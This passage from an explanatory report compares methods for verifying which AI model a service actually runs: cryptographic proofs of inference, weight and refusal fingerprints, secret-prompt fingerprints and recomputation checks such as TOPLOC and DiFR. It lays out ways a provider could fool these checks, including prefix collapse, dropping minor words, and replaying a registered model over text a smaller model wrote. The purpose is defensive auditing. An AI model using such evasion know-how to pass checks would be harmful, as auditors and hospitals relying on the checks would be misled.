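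The measure is unreliable for a *mixture of experts*, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, and the calculation counts only those. When Solberg ran Sable on a mixture of experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the measure was between 3.4 and 6.3, up to 13 times higher than before with the same processor and program. He explains that some of the work, such as committing to all 30 billion weights, doesn't shrink when a token uses only a tenth of them.

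### Sable: whole replies from an open model

Solberg timed three proofs of the same length, and each took 92.5 seconds, to within 0.1 seconds. Using encyclopaedia text instead of random tokens, or choosing the reply's tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable, made almost no difference, because the prover does the same work regardless of the text.

His own server, which computes in whole numbers, took 1.86 seconds to process the prompt and write the 16 tokens, so the proof took 50 times as long as the inference. For 16,384 tokens the factor was 41. But a provider that didn't need proofs would use a faster server. The factor is about 90 when the comparison is with SGLang, a widely used serving program, running an ordinary 8-bit version of the model.

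A low factor may also just mean that the inference was slow. The factor for Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17 because Solberg's server generates text from this model five times more slowly than from a larger one. The proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone, about the same ratio as before.

At a public rental price of $2.50 an hour, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and a 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. Putting four 4,096-token requests into one proof lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per request. However, whoever checks the combined proof needs all four prompts, so a provider can combine only requests from the same customer. The graphics processor's 96 gigabytes of memory were not enough for a 32,000-token request.

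The size of the proofs would affect the hospital more than their price. If it received a thousand answers a day, each with a 135 MiB proof, it would download about 140 gigabytes daily, and checking the proofs would take one processor core more than five hours. Solberg therefore describes the current version as a tool for auditors.

### FlashProve: hidden weights and short texts

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and published it on 2 November 2026. It handles a much larger model than Sable does and keeps the weights secret. It runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because it loads the model one layer at a time, but the host computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of memory, according to Help Net Security.

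The usual figure for its speed, 110 tokens per second, includes the tokens that the model reads. By default, a proof covers a *window* of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that one further token is the one to which the whole-number model assigns the highest probability. A batch of 24 windows takes 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds per checked token. At that rate, proving each token of a 500-token reply separately would take about 77 minutes of the processor's time.

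Anthropic also offers a setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this setting was not measurably slower. But it accepts some tokens that aren't the model's first choice, so the assurance is weaker. A reply from a closely related model might also pass.

The looser rule is necessary if the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model. Anthropic compared 192 replies from such a model with the whole-number model's choices, and according to Ticong, none matched at every position. Solberg quotes Anthropic's finding that the two models' top choices differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if mismatches occurred independently, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout.

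Anthropic compared the proving time with the time vLLM, another popular serving program, took to read the same prompts on eight H100s. For each second of processor time that vLLM used, FlashProve needed about 72 seconds, or 94 at the heaviest load tested. This is still a large advance if Anthropic's figure for VerInf, an earlier system, is right. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's account, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which is more than 5,000 times slower than FlashProve.

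The earlier limit of about 16 million requests per commitment assumes full batches of 24. Solberg gives the exact limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests. A service that proved a million replies a day in full batches would need a new commitment and register entry every 16 days. If it proved replies one at a time to avoid delays, it would need them every 17 hours.

FlashProve is not ready for hospital use. A patient's notes could easily exceed 1,024 tokens, and the system works only on mixture-of-experts models. According to its code repository, it is an unmaintained research artefact. Anthropic has announced no plan to attach proofs to answers from its commercial model, Claude.

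### FlashProve-Next: spot checks on an ordinary server

The random checks described earlier come from an unreviewed preprint by Song, an independent researcher. They avoid the mismatch that Anthropic found because the provider keeps its usual floating-point model. However, they guarantee only that the share of the work that is wrong is below a chosen limit.

The default share is one half. At that share, a random check misses the wrong steps half the time, so the chance that all 105 checks miss them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a cheating provider making 2⁶⁴ private attempts, which raises its chance of success to only about 1 in 2⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

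The proof needs three sets of 105 checks, or 315 in all. One set covers the computation on the prompt, one the computation on the reply, and one the choice of tokens. With a single set, a provider could cheat on short replies to long prompts. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation, so the provider could use a cheaper model for the whole reply and remain far below the limit.

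Lowering the limit from 50% to 30% requires 615 checks and about twice the work. Song defends the 50% default, arguing that real cheating is usually crude and spoils most of the steps. In a test of quantisation, 68% of the matrix products fell outside the tolerance, and the share rose to 100% when steps that depend on a wrong step were also counted. A provider that wanted to stay just under the limit would have to keep two models loaded and could save at most half the computation.

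Half the computation still costs a large service a lot of money, though, and a provider knows the limit in advance. The limit on tokens is more worrying for the hospital, because a provider could change "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long reply and stay far below it. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against such small changes.

The preprint also excludes two larger kinds of cheating:

- **Prefix collapse.** The provider sets the intermediate results for most of the prompt to zero after an early layer. In an 80-layer model this could remove 92% of the computation on that part of the prompt, by Song's estimate, while only about 4% of the work counted as wrong. Nobody has measured what it does to the quality of the answers. Song considers the method exotic because it would serve no purpose except to fool the checks.
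- **Dropping minor words.** A model gives most earlier words very little weight when it chooses the next one, and leaving them out may change the result by no more than rounding does. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew exactly which ones to drop could save 12 to 15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more intermediate value lowered these savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

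Song checked about 3.8 million pieces of computation across five models and found none that the rules would wrongly reject, so honest providers should pass reliably.

The proving tests are much less complete. The 450-second proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights and used 153 checks instead of 315. That is enough only if the random numbers come from outside, so that the provider can't retry as often. The proof took almost five times as long as Sable's proof of every step for a model about 50 times larger. Sable doesn't hide the weights, but the comparison suggests that random checking has not yet made proofs fast. A test with 4 billion weights ran only in a development setting. Another, on a 30-billion-weight model, took 1.5 seconds but proved just one part of the full statement and used publicly visible pieces of the weights.

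According to Song, it is an open question whether the newest prover is zero-knowledge. Until someone proves that it is, a company that uses it risks revealing its secret weights. The company also has to prove once that its commitment is well formed. This took an hour for the 0.6-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card, and would take more than two days for 32 billion weights if the time grew in proportion. The stored commitment takes up to 64 bytes per weight, or about 26 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

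### The accuracy lost to whole numbers

Sable and FlashProve avoid these tolerances by proving a whole-number model exactly, with some loss of quality. Solberg measured this loss in four ways. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token of a real text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of positions where the whole-number model and the original assign the highest probability to the same token. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains 1,319 school mathematics problems.

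| Model | Increase in perplexity | Agreement with the original | MMLU score, before and after | GSM8K score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

Many of the disagreements are harmless. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions predict different tokens at 13.7% of positions, yet the original predicts the next token correctly 62.0% of the time and the whole-number model 60.4%. Where they disagree, often both predictions are wrong or the two tokens are almost equally likely. Ordinary quantisation also causes disagreements. A common 8-bit format differed from the originals at about 5% of positions but raised perplexity by less than 1%.

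A model's behaviour can also change with little effect on its test scores. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style. The whole-number version began 527 that way, but its score was only 1.7 points lower. A hospital using the model would notice the change in style. Solberg did not test whether the whole-number version still refused the same dangerous requests.

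He traced part of the loss by making one step at a time more precise. For Qwen2.5-32B, the step that mattered most compares each token with earlier ones to decide which are relevant. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the numbers in that step removed 37% of the perplexity gap. He estimated that this would make proofs take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384. A different step mattered most for Qwen3-32B, so a provider would need to test each model separately.

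In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) studied nine models and similarly found that rounding the intermediate results reduced quality more than rounding the weights. In several large models, much of the loss came from the lookup table for the inverse square root, which the model uses to rescale its numbers. Making only that table finer restored quality almost to normal. This probably wasn't a problem in Sable because its prover first moves each number into a narrow range, where the table is already fine enough.

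*NanoZK* reports that its lookup tables change perplexity by less than 0.0001, but this may not hold for large models. The tests used small models, which may not have the weakness that Yoon and colleagues found in large ones.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether using even fewer bits, which sacrifices accuracy, would speed up a modified version of DeepProve, and found that the proving time did not fall in proportion. They also found that imitating floating-point arithmetic exactly inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, which explains why designers accept whole numbers.

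The simplest solution for a register is to have the auditor test the whole-number model, the provider register that same version, and customers receive its answers. Registering the original and publishing the measured gap between the two versions would be worse, because the hospital couldn't tell from a few average scores whether the model's advice on a particular drug had changed.

### Projections and a vendor's claims

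The table lists *NanoZK* with a single small layer because nobody has timed it on a complete language model. The layer has a *width* of 128, meaning that it keeps 128 values for each token, while even GPT-2 uses 768. At width 256, the proof of a whole layer no longer fitted in 64 gigabytes of memory. The often-quoted figures for GPT-2, about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence or 2 minutes on twelve graphics processors, are projections. They assume that a graphics processor would be 15 to 30 times faster than the processor used in the tests.

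Such projections can be far off. Before writing his prover, Solberg calculated from the hardware's specifications that a 4,096-token proof would take about 38 seconds, accurate to within a factor of two, but it took 92.5 seconds. His forecast for 16,384 tokens was closer, though the proof still took 1.6 times as long as predicted. He had predicted the amount of work to within 5%, but at the shorter length the processor spent much of its time on thousands of tiny steps that it couldn't speed up.

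The same caution applies to his plan for smaller proofs. He wants to generate a second, much shorter proof that the verifier accepted the large one, and send customers only the short proof. He estimates that the first layer of this would add about 10% to the work. So far he has built only the part that handles hashing.

The company Attestable claims to have already produced small proofs. In August 2026 it announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem considered impossible. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's review of the published numbers, Attestable reported running Gemma 4 31B on one H100 and proving one 16,000-token text at 53 tokens per second and four 4,000-token texts at 77 tokens per second. The reported proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and took 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check.

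The speeds are believable, since Sable reaches 41 and 65 tokens per second on workloads of the same shape with a model of similar size. The proof sizes and checking times would be a much bigger advance, because Sable's proof of the longer text is over forty times larger.

Outsiders can't test Attestable's figures. According to noze, the company labelled its results "alpha" and named neither the proof system nor the settings that determine its security. Infobae reported in November that the company still hadn't published its code. A fast prover is easy to build if it doesn't have to be sound, so without those details the figures are only a vendor's claim. Sable, FlashProve and FlashProve-Next all have published code, so others can repeat their measurements.

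### Proving every reply or one in a hundred

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply from Qwen2.5-32B. Based on Solberg's measurements of servers handling 32 requests at once, each request would take 1.4 seconds of processor time with the ordinary 8-bit model and 2.4 seconds with the whole-number model. At the rate he measured for 4,096 tokens, proving all 4,608 tokens would take about 104 seconds. The table combines these figures with his rental price of $2.50 an hour, assuming every processor is busy all day.

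| Service | Processors for replies | Processors for proofs | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit model, no proofs | 16 | 0 | $970 |
| Whole-number model, no proofs | 28 | 0 | $1,670 |
| Whole-number model, one reply in 100 proved | 28 | 12 | $2,390 |
| Whole-number model, every reply proved | 28 | 1,204 | $73,900 |

Proving every reply would cost about 76 times as much as the ordinary service. Few customers would pay that, except perhaps for rare and important decisions. Proving one reply in a hundred costs about two and a half times as much as the ordinary service, and proofs account for only half of the increase. The other half comes from using the slower whole-number model for every reply, which is necessary because the provider doesn't know in advance which replies it will have to prove. This half could fall, because much of the slowness comes from Solberg's method of reading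 prompts, which is less thoroughly tuned than SGLang's.

Proofs in FlashProve take 72 to 94 times as much processor time as reading the prompts, so proving one request in a hundred would add 72 to 94% to that reading time. The provider would also need a new commitment only about every four and a half years, if it filled every batch.

The hospital's protection depends on how often the provider cheats. If the hospital sends 3,000 requests, it receives about 30 proofs. Like the 30 random challenges described earlier, these will almost certainly expose a provider that swaps the model for a tenth of requests, but one that swaps it for a hundredth would escape 74% of the time. The hospital would need to send about 30,000 requests to catch the provider that cheats less often with 95% confidence. The provider must also send its replies before the requests to be proved are chosen, or it could use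 the registered model only for those requests.

A single altered answer has a 99% chance of escaping random selection. To catch one, the hospital needs the right to choose which answer is checked. If a reply recommends a strange dose, the hospital could demand a proof of that reply, which would cost about 7 cents, provided that both sides had kept the prompt, the answer and the seed.

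## Experiments that recognise a model by its behaviour or its weights

If a provider offers no proofs, an investigator can still try to recognise its model by a fingerprint. Researchers have found fingerprints in models' answers, in their weights and internal values, and in secret responses that owners train into them. In controlled tests, the best fingerprints identify a model's family almost without error. But they are poor evidence that a model is unaltered, because a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning can also survive tampering.

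### Eight prompts for an unknown model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a program that identifies the language model behind an application from its answers to eight prompts. The program was meant for security testers, but a hospital could use it in the same way.

Two of the prompts ask who created the model and which model it is. Others ask how large its training data was, when that data ends, whether climate change is a pressing issue, whether 9/11 was real and how to build a bomb. The last prompt is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Cai and colleagues found that models often misidentify themselves, but a wrong answer is as useful here as a right one if the model gives it consistently. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi. Models also refuse the bomb question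 in different words.

The answers depend on the hidden prompt and the temperature as well as the model. Pasquini and colleagues therefore simulated many applications, with 60 hidden prompts and a range of temperatures. Some also added retrieved documents to the user's text or told the model to reason step by step. The researchers collected answers from 42 models in 75 set-ups each, then tested the program on set-ups with different hidden prompts.

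To compare answers, the program first uses a standard tool to turn each one into 1,024 numbers, which are similar for texts of similar meaning. A small neural network then learns which patterns in these numbers belong to which model. In a second version, the network condenses the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers, and the program looks for the closest signature in a database. This version suits a register better because the operator can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining the network.

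| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose among 42 known models, eight prompts | 95.3% |
| The same, first three prompts only | About 90% |
| Match signatures of models used in training | 91% |
| Match signatures of models added later | 81.2% |
| Notice that a model is not in the database | 82.3% |

The lower figures are more relevant to a register, which would have to add models constantly. The program did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it recognised about 85% of the time. It mostly confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it, and these are the errors that do a register the most harm. The list of 42 contains no quantised copies, so the test doesn't show whether the program would detect one.

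Pasquini and colleagues also compared the signatures of five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original's. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, because it still answered most other prompts as before. The most distant was UltraMedical, a medical model whose answers named OpenAI as its developer. This is the opposite of what a hospital needs, because a signature check could accept a model that has lost its safety training and reject an ordinary medical adaptation.

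*Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint, tested LLMmap on the harder task of finding the parent of each of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five of them and in the top three for eleven. A true parent scored better than a false one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLMmap is therefore reasonably good at recognising the models in its database but weak at tracing their descendants.

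### The direction of the weights

An investigator who has the weights can trace descendants much more reliably. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) begins by writing all of a model's weights as one long list and treating the list as a vector. It then compares two models by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

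The toy model's weights of 0.5 and 2, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the altered weights of 0.6 and 2:

(0.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 2) / (2.062 × 2.088) = 0.999.

A model with weights of 2 and −0.5 would score 0.

Zeng and colleagues compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had built from it and four separately trained models of the same size. The descendants all scored above 0.99 for similarity, and the unrelated models all scored below 0.02. Further training evidently changes the direction of a model's weights very little. When the researchers forced the direction to change during fine-tuning, the model's scores on standard tests soon fell to the level of guessing.

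However, two files can hold different numbers and still compute the same answers. For example, multiplying a value by 2 and then by 6 gives the same result as multiplying it by 3 and then by 4, because both pairs multiply to 12. HuRef therefore compares certain products of weight matrices, which stay the same in all the equivalent versions that the researchers identified.

With these products, the ten descendants scored between 0.91 and 1.00 and the four unrelated models at most 0.03. The two lowest-scoring descendants had been trained further on Chinese text. The highest-scoring unrelated model was LLaMA-2, which Meta trained separately as the successor to LLaMA. So the method distinguishes even two models of the same size from the same company, if the company trained each from scratch.

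Another method like HuRef, described in the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), measures how widely the weights are spread in the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones. This spread stays very stable during further training.

### The direction of refusal

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) take their fingerprint from a model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while reading a prompt. They give the model thousands of harmful requests, which it should refuse, and thousands of harmless ones. In each layer, they average the last token's activations for each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the direction in which the activations move when the model is about to refuse.

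Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the next layer's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the average of the two is (0.7, 0.7), and rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.71, 0.71). The real method averages over the middle 90% of the layers. Xu and Sheng used about 10,000 prompts, but 500 gave nearly the same fingerprint.

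They tested seven base models with 2 to 70 billion weights, along with popular versions that other developers had made from them. The table compares their cosine similarities with HuRef's.

| Relation to the base model | HuRef | Refusal fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised | – | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| Merged with another model | – | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| *Distilled* (trained to imitate another model) | – | 0.53 to 0.63 |
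| Refusals removed | – | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Pruned | – | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Trained independently | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The refusal figures for the distilled and pruned models come from comparisons with other descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, not with the base model. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, weakens the fingerprint more than most fine-tuning does. Still, every related model in the table scores well above every unrelated one. UltraMedical, which looked so unlike its parent under LLMmap, scored 0.73 against a quantised copy of the parent.

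In the largest test, Xu and Sheng correctly matched each of 76 derived models to one of six base families. The task was easier than it sounds, because the fingerprint has as many entries as the model's width and the families range from 2 to 70 billion weights, so counting the entries would probably have separated several of them. HuRef and REEF, another method that needs access to the model's internals, also scored 100% in a smaller comparison.

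The paper is careless in places. Its text gives the similarity of ordinary derivatives as above 0.80, though its table includes values as low as 0.67, and its bibliography credits LLMmap to the wrong authors. But the gap between related and unrelated models is so large that small errors would hardly matter. Unrelated models would be expected to have similarities near zero, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude.

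### Secret prompts with trained answers

An owner can also add a fingerprint on purpose. *OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, describes OML 1.0 ("open, monetizable and loyal"), a system for owners who want to let other companies download and run their models but still charge for their use. Before giving anyone a copy, the owner trains the model on secret prompts, each paired with a particular response.

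A company that hosts a copy of the model agrees to request permission for every query it answers and deposits money as security. Checkers, posing as ordinary users, then send secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the response that the model was trained to give, but its operator never requested permission for that query, the checker submits the response as evidence and the operator can lose its deposit. Because every copy has its own set of secret prompts, the checker can also tell whose copy it is. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because it relies on catching and fining offenders after the misuse instead of preventing it.

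The owner needs many secret prompts, because each one stops being secret once a host has received it. Sending ten a day to one host for three years would use up about 11,000. But each secret prompt is paired with a response the model would not normally choose, and training it on enough of these pairs could make its ordinary answers worse. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by choosing responses that are unusual but not absurd.

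Suppose the prompt is "With breakfast I like to drink", and the model gives coffee a probability of 50%, tea 30%, juice 12%, milk 4% and water 2%. The owner sets a threshold of, say, 90%. Coffee, tea and juice together reach 92%, so the owner excludes them and picks one of the next few words at random, perhaps water. For a longer response, the owner adds the model's most probable continuation. The owner then trains the model to answer "water" to this prompt. Since the model already gave water some probability, its weights should need less change than for an answer like "gravel". According to Xu and Sheng, one model can hold tens of thousands of these fingerprints.

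An unrelated model might also answer "water" perhaps 2% of the time. But if the owner tries five such prompts and the answers are independent, an unrelated model has about a three in a billion chance of giving all five trained responses.

Other people's changes to the model can weaken the training. Xu and Sheng tested two earlier methods of this kind, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, on 48 derived models. The secret responses appeared in 52.1% and 58.3% of cases, while the methods that read weights or activations identified every base model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the secret prompts, because a guess among six families would be right about one time in six, while a secret response would almost never appear by luck. Secret prompts also work through an ordinary chat window, whereas the other methods in the comparison need access to the model itself.

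Secret prompts have a more basic weakness for the hospital. They protect an owner from a dishonest host, but if the provider made the model, it also knows the prompts and could make a substitute give the right responses. They are useful when different companies make and host the model, because the maker, or an auditor working with it, could then test the host on the hospital's behalf.

### Why a lasting fingerprint misses tampering

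Suppose the hospital's provider fine-tunes its model without registering the new version. An inspector later obtains the weights and finds that the refusal fingerprint matches the registered one at 0.90. This is strong evidence that the new model descends from the registered one. But the score could be 0.90 whether the fine-tuning made the model more polite or taught it to recommend the wrong dose of one drug, because neither change has much to do with refusals.

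Quantised copies score 0.97, so a threshold strict enough to detect quantisation as an unregistered change would also stop the inspector from recognising those copies as relatives. The byte-based distance that Gao and colleagues propose has the same problem. An inspector who has the weights doesn't need a stricter fingerprint anyway, because the digest already detects every change.

The inspector should therefore compute the digest first and, if it doesn't match, use the fingerprint to find out whether the model is related to the registered one.

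Xu and Sheng suggest one exception. Their fingerprint score fell to about 0.5 for two models deliberately altered to suppress refusals, so they propose using a large drop as a warning of safety tampering. This is plausible, because the fingerprint measures refusals directly. However, both altered models were versions of Llama 3, while the listed base models include Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3, so part of the drop may come from comparing different generations. Distillation and pruning also produced low scores. An inspector could treat a low score as a reason to test the model's refusals, but not as proof of tampering.

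Fingerprints based on answers can change after fine-tuning, as UltraMedical's did, but they can also miss important changes. A different hidden prompt may also affect them even when the weights are the same. Statistical audits of live services, covered in a later section, reduce this uncertainty by comparing many more answers with those of a trusted copy.

None of these fingerprints is dependable against a determined adversary who knows which one the investigator will use.

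### A 1% error rate across 10,000 models

Even an accurate fingerprint can mislead if an investigator compares it with a large register. Suppose a register holds 10,000 models, and the fingerprint wrongly matches an unrelated model 1% of the time. An investigator tests an unknown service that runs one of the registered models. Assuming the fingerprint never misses a true match, the search produces:

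- 1 true match
- about 100 false matches (1% of the other 9,999)

Each of these matches has only about a 1% chance of being right. If the service ran an unregistered model, the search would still produce about 100 matches, all false. To average only one false match per hundred searches, the investigator would need a false-match rate of about one in a million.

The hospital's search is easier because it knows which model the provider claims to run, so it compares the service with only that register entry. A randomly chosen substitute has a 1% chance of passing. But a provider would probably pick a smaller or quantised model from the same family, which is far more likely to pass than the average model in the register.

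The opposite error, accusing an honest service, also matters when auditors check many services. Suppose they test 1,000 services, ten of which are cheating, with a method that is wrong 4.7% of the time, LLMmap's error rate on known models. They would wrongly accuse about 47 of the 990 honest services. Even if they caught all ten cheats, more than four in five of their accusations would be false. They should therefore treat a mismatch as grounds for a closer check, such as demanding a proof of inference.

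Small experiments can't establish a false-match rate as low as one in a million. Xu and Sheng found no false matches among the 28 pairs formed by eight independently trained models. If the pairs were independent, that result alone would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The scores were so close to zero that the real rate is probably far lower for models with no shared history. But a large register would contain many related models. If 300 of them descended from Llama 3.1, a search for one might return all 300, and each would be a correct family match.

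### Two people who claim the same model

Companies also use fingerprints to settle who made a model, but a false claimant can use them too. The claimant could give a public model some unusual prompts, record its answers, and announce that they had trained those answers into it. Or they could take a copy of the model, add their own secret responses, and present these as proof of ownership. The copy might then contain both the owner's fingerprint and the claimant's.

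Chain & Hash makes the first kind of claim much harder. According to Xu and Sheng, the owner links the secret questions and answers cryptographically, so nobody can feasibly produce a competing set that fits. A claimant who has only collected answers can't show the required link.

A dated ledger entry helps with both kinds of claim. Before releasing the model in March, the owner publishes a digest of its weights and a commitment to the secret prompts and responses. In a dispute, the owner reveals the prompts, and a judge checks them against the commitment. Another claimant whose entry dates from May can't show that he chose his prompts before the release.

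The judge can also test both sets of prompts on the file whose digest the owner recorded in March. If the claimant implanted his responses in a later copy, the March file will give the owner's responses but not the claimant's. If the claimant only collected answers from the public model, the March file may give those too, and the judge has to rely on the dates.

As in Park and colleagues' ownership system, a thief could still register a stolen model before its owner does. The owner should therefore register the model as soon as training ends, before many people have access to the weights.

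### Publishing a fingerprint with a proof

Most outsiders can't compute HuRef's fingerprint for a closed-weight model, so they would have to rely on the provider to publish it. Zeng and colleagues note that the provider could publish a random fingerprint, calculate the real one incorrectly, or publish the fingerprint of model A while serving model B.

They propose that the provider commit to its weights and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the fingerprint came from those weights. This deals with the first two problems without revealing the weights. For the third, the provider must also prove that it ran inference with the same committed weights.

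Unlike a proof of inference, the fingerprint also indicates where the weights came from. If a company registered a model as entirely its own work, but the fingerprint closely matched Llama's, the authority would have good reason to question the claim, even without seeing the company's weights.

HuRef publishes its fingerprint as a picture of a dog rather than as the matrix products, which would reveal some of the model's design, such as its width. Related models should have similar-looking dogs. In a test, 72 college-educated people each answered 51 questions, and 94.74% of the answers were right. That is impressive for a comparison by eye, but a register needs something more exact. According to Zeng and colleagues, the image generator occasionally produces similar dogs for unrelated models or different dogs for closely related ones. They also offer a limited numerical comparison between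 two models, with its own proof.

Xu and Sheng would publish a short string of bits instead. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the refusal fingerprint lies on. Similar fingerprints lie on the same side of most planes, so their strings share most bits. This is simpler than generating pictures, but it loses precision. The pruned model's strings had similarity scores of only 0.08 to 0.16 with those of its relatives, while some unrelated models scored as high as 0.13. With the cut-off of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest for the full fingerprint, the pruned model would be classed as unrelated to its own family.

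Xu and Sheng have not built their proof, and they expect large models to be a serious obstacle. They argue that their proof would be simpler than HuRef's because it wouldn't have to cover generating an image. But it would have to cover running the model on hundreds of prompts, whereas HuRef calculates its products directly from the weights.

Newer proof systems may make this practical. With 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, the provider would have to prove the computation on 10,000 tokens. At the speed Solberg measured for a model with 32 billion weights, this would take about four minutes, and the full set of 10,000 prompts would take about 75 minutes. His system doesn't hide the weights, so a zero-knowledge version would take longer, but the provider would make the proof only once per release. The conversion to whole numbers should matter little here, because quantisation barely changes the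 fingerprint.

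## Tests of cheaper evidence: recomputation, partial openings and secure hardware

Full proofs take dozens of times as much computation as the replies they cover, while fingerprints identify a model's family but not its exact weights. Several methods fall between the two in computation and strength of evidence. They take less computation than full proofs because the hospital accepts an extra condition. Depending on the method, it must find a checker who has the weights, rely on one of two providers being honest, tolerate some undetected changes, or trust a chip maker.

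### Rerunning a reply

The most direct check is for someone who has the registered weights to run the model on the same prompt and compare the results. This is faster than producing the reply because a model generates tokens one at a time, while a checker already has the whole reply and can process all its tokens at once. According to *DiFR*, checking is often three to five times faster. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model with computers that its developers did not control, reports a speedup of up to 100 times for its own checks.

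Anyone with suitable hardware can check an open-weight model this way. For a closed-weight model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can run the check, and the hospital has to trust that party's report.

Because of rounding, two honest runs rarely agree exactly, so the checker needs a rule for how much difference to accept. TOPLOC and DiFR use different rules.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

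*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations and sends a compact record of their positions and values along with the reply. The checker runs the registered model over the prompt and reply, finds its own 128 largest activations, and compares them with the record.

The record is a polynomial that passes through the largest activation values. If the two largest were 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, the polynomial would be the line 3 + 2x, and the provider would send only the numbers 3 and 2. For 128 points it sends 128 such numbers, using whole-number arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B for those tokens.

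TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Computers store a fractional number as digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.25 × 10², and the exponent gives the number's rough size. Ong and colleagues ran the same model in two ways on 2,000 prompts and compared the activations. The exponents matched 99.5% of the time among the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

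A reply passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits are close wherever the exponents agree. The table shows how far apart honest and dishonest cases were in the tests.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model on other hardware or software | At most 28 |
| A different model | At least 125 |
| A hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
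| A hidden prompt to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden prompt to praise tacos | At least 67 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the limit of 38 after analysing these errors, so the tests show a wide gap between the cases but don't measure an error rate for new models. They also expect small changes, such as slight fine-tuning or a minor edit to the prompt, to be much harder to detect. In early experiments, they could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit inference, but the difference was so small that the checker might need the same hardware and software as the provider.

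A provider can also cheat without changing the activations. It can write the reply with a small model, run the registered model once over the finished text, and send the activations from that run. The check will pass because the registered model did process the text, although it didn't write it. Processing a finished text costs less than writing it, so the provider may still save money.

Ong and colleagues warn that customers could cheat too, by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors so that an honest provider fails the check. This would matter if the provider had to pay a fine for each failure.

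### DiFR: repeating the random choices

The main method in *DiFR* lets a checker detect when a small model wrote the reply. The provider and checker use the same random seed, so the checker can work out which token the registered model should have chosen at each position.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each possible token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers. In this example the temperature is 1:

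| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| weekly | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| never | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

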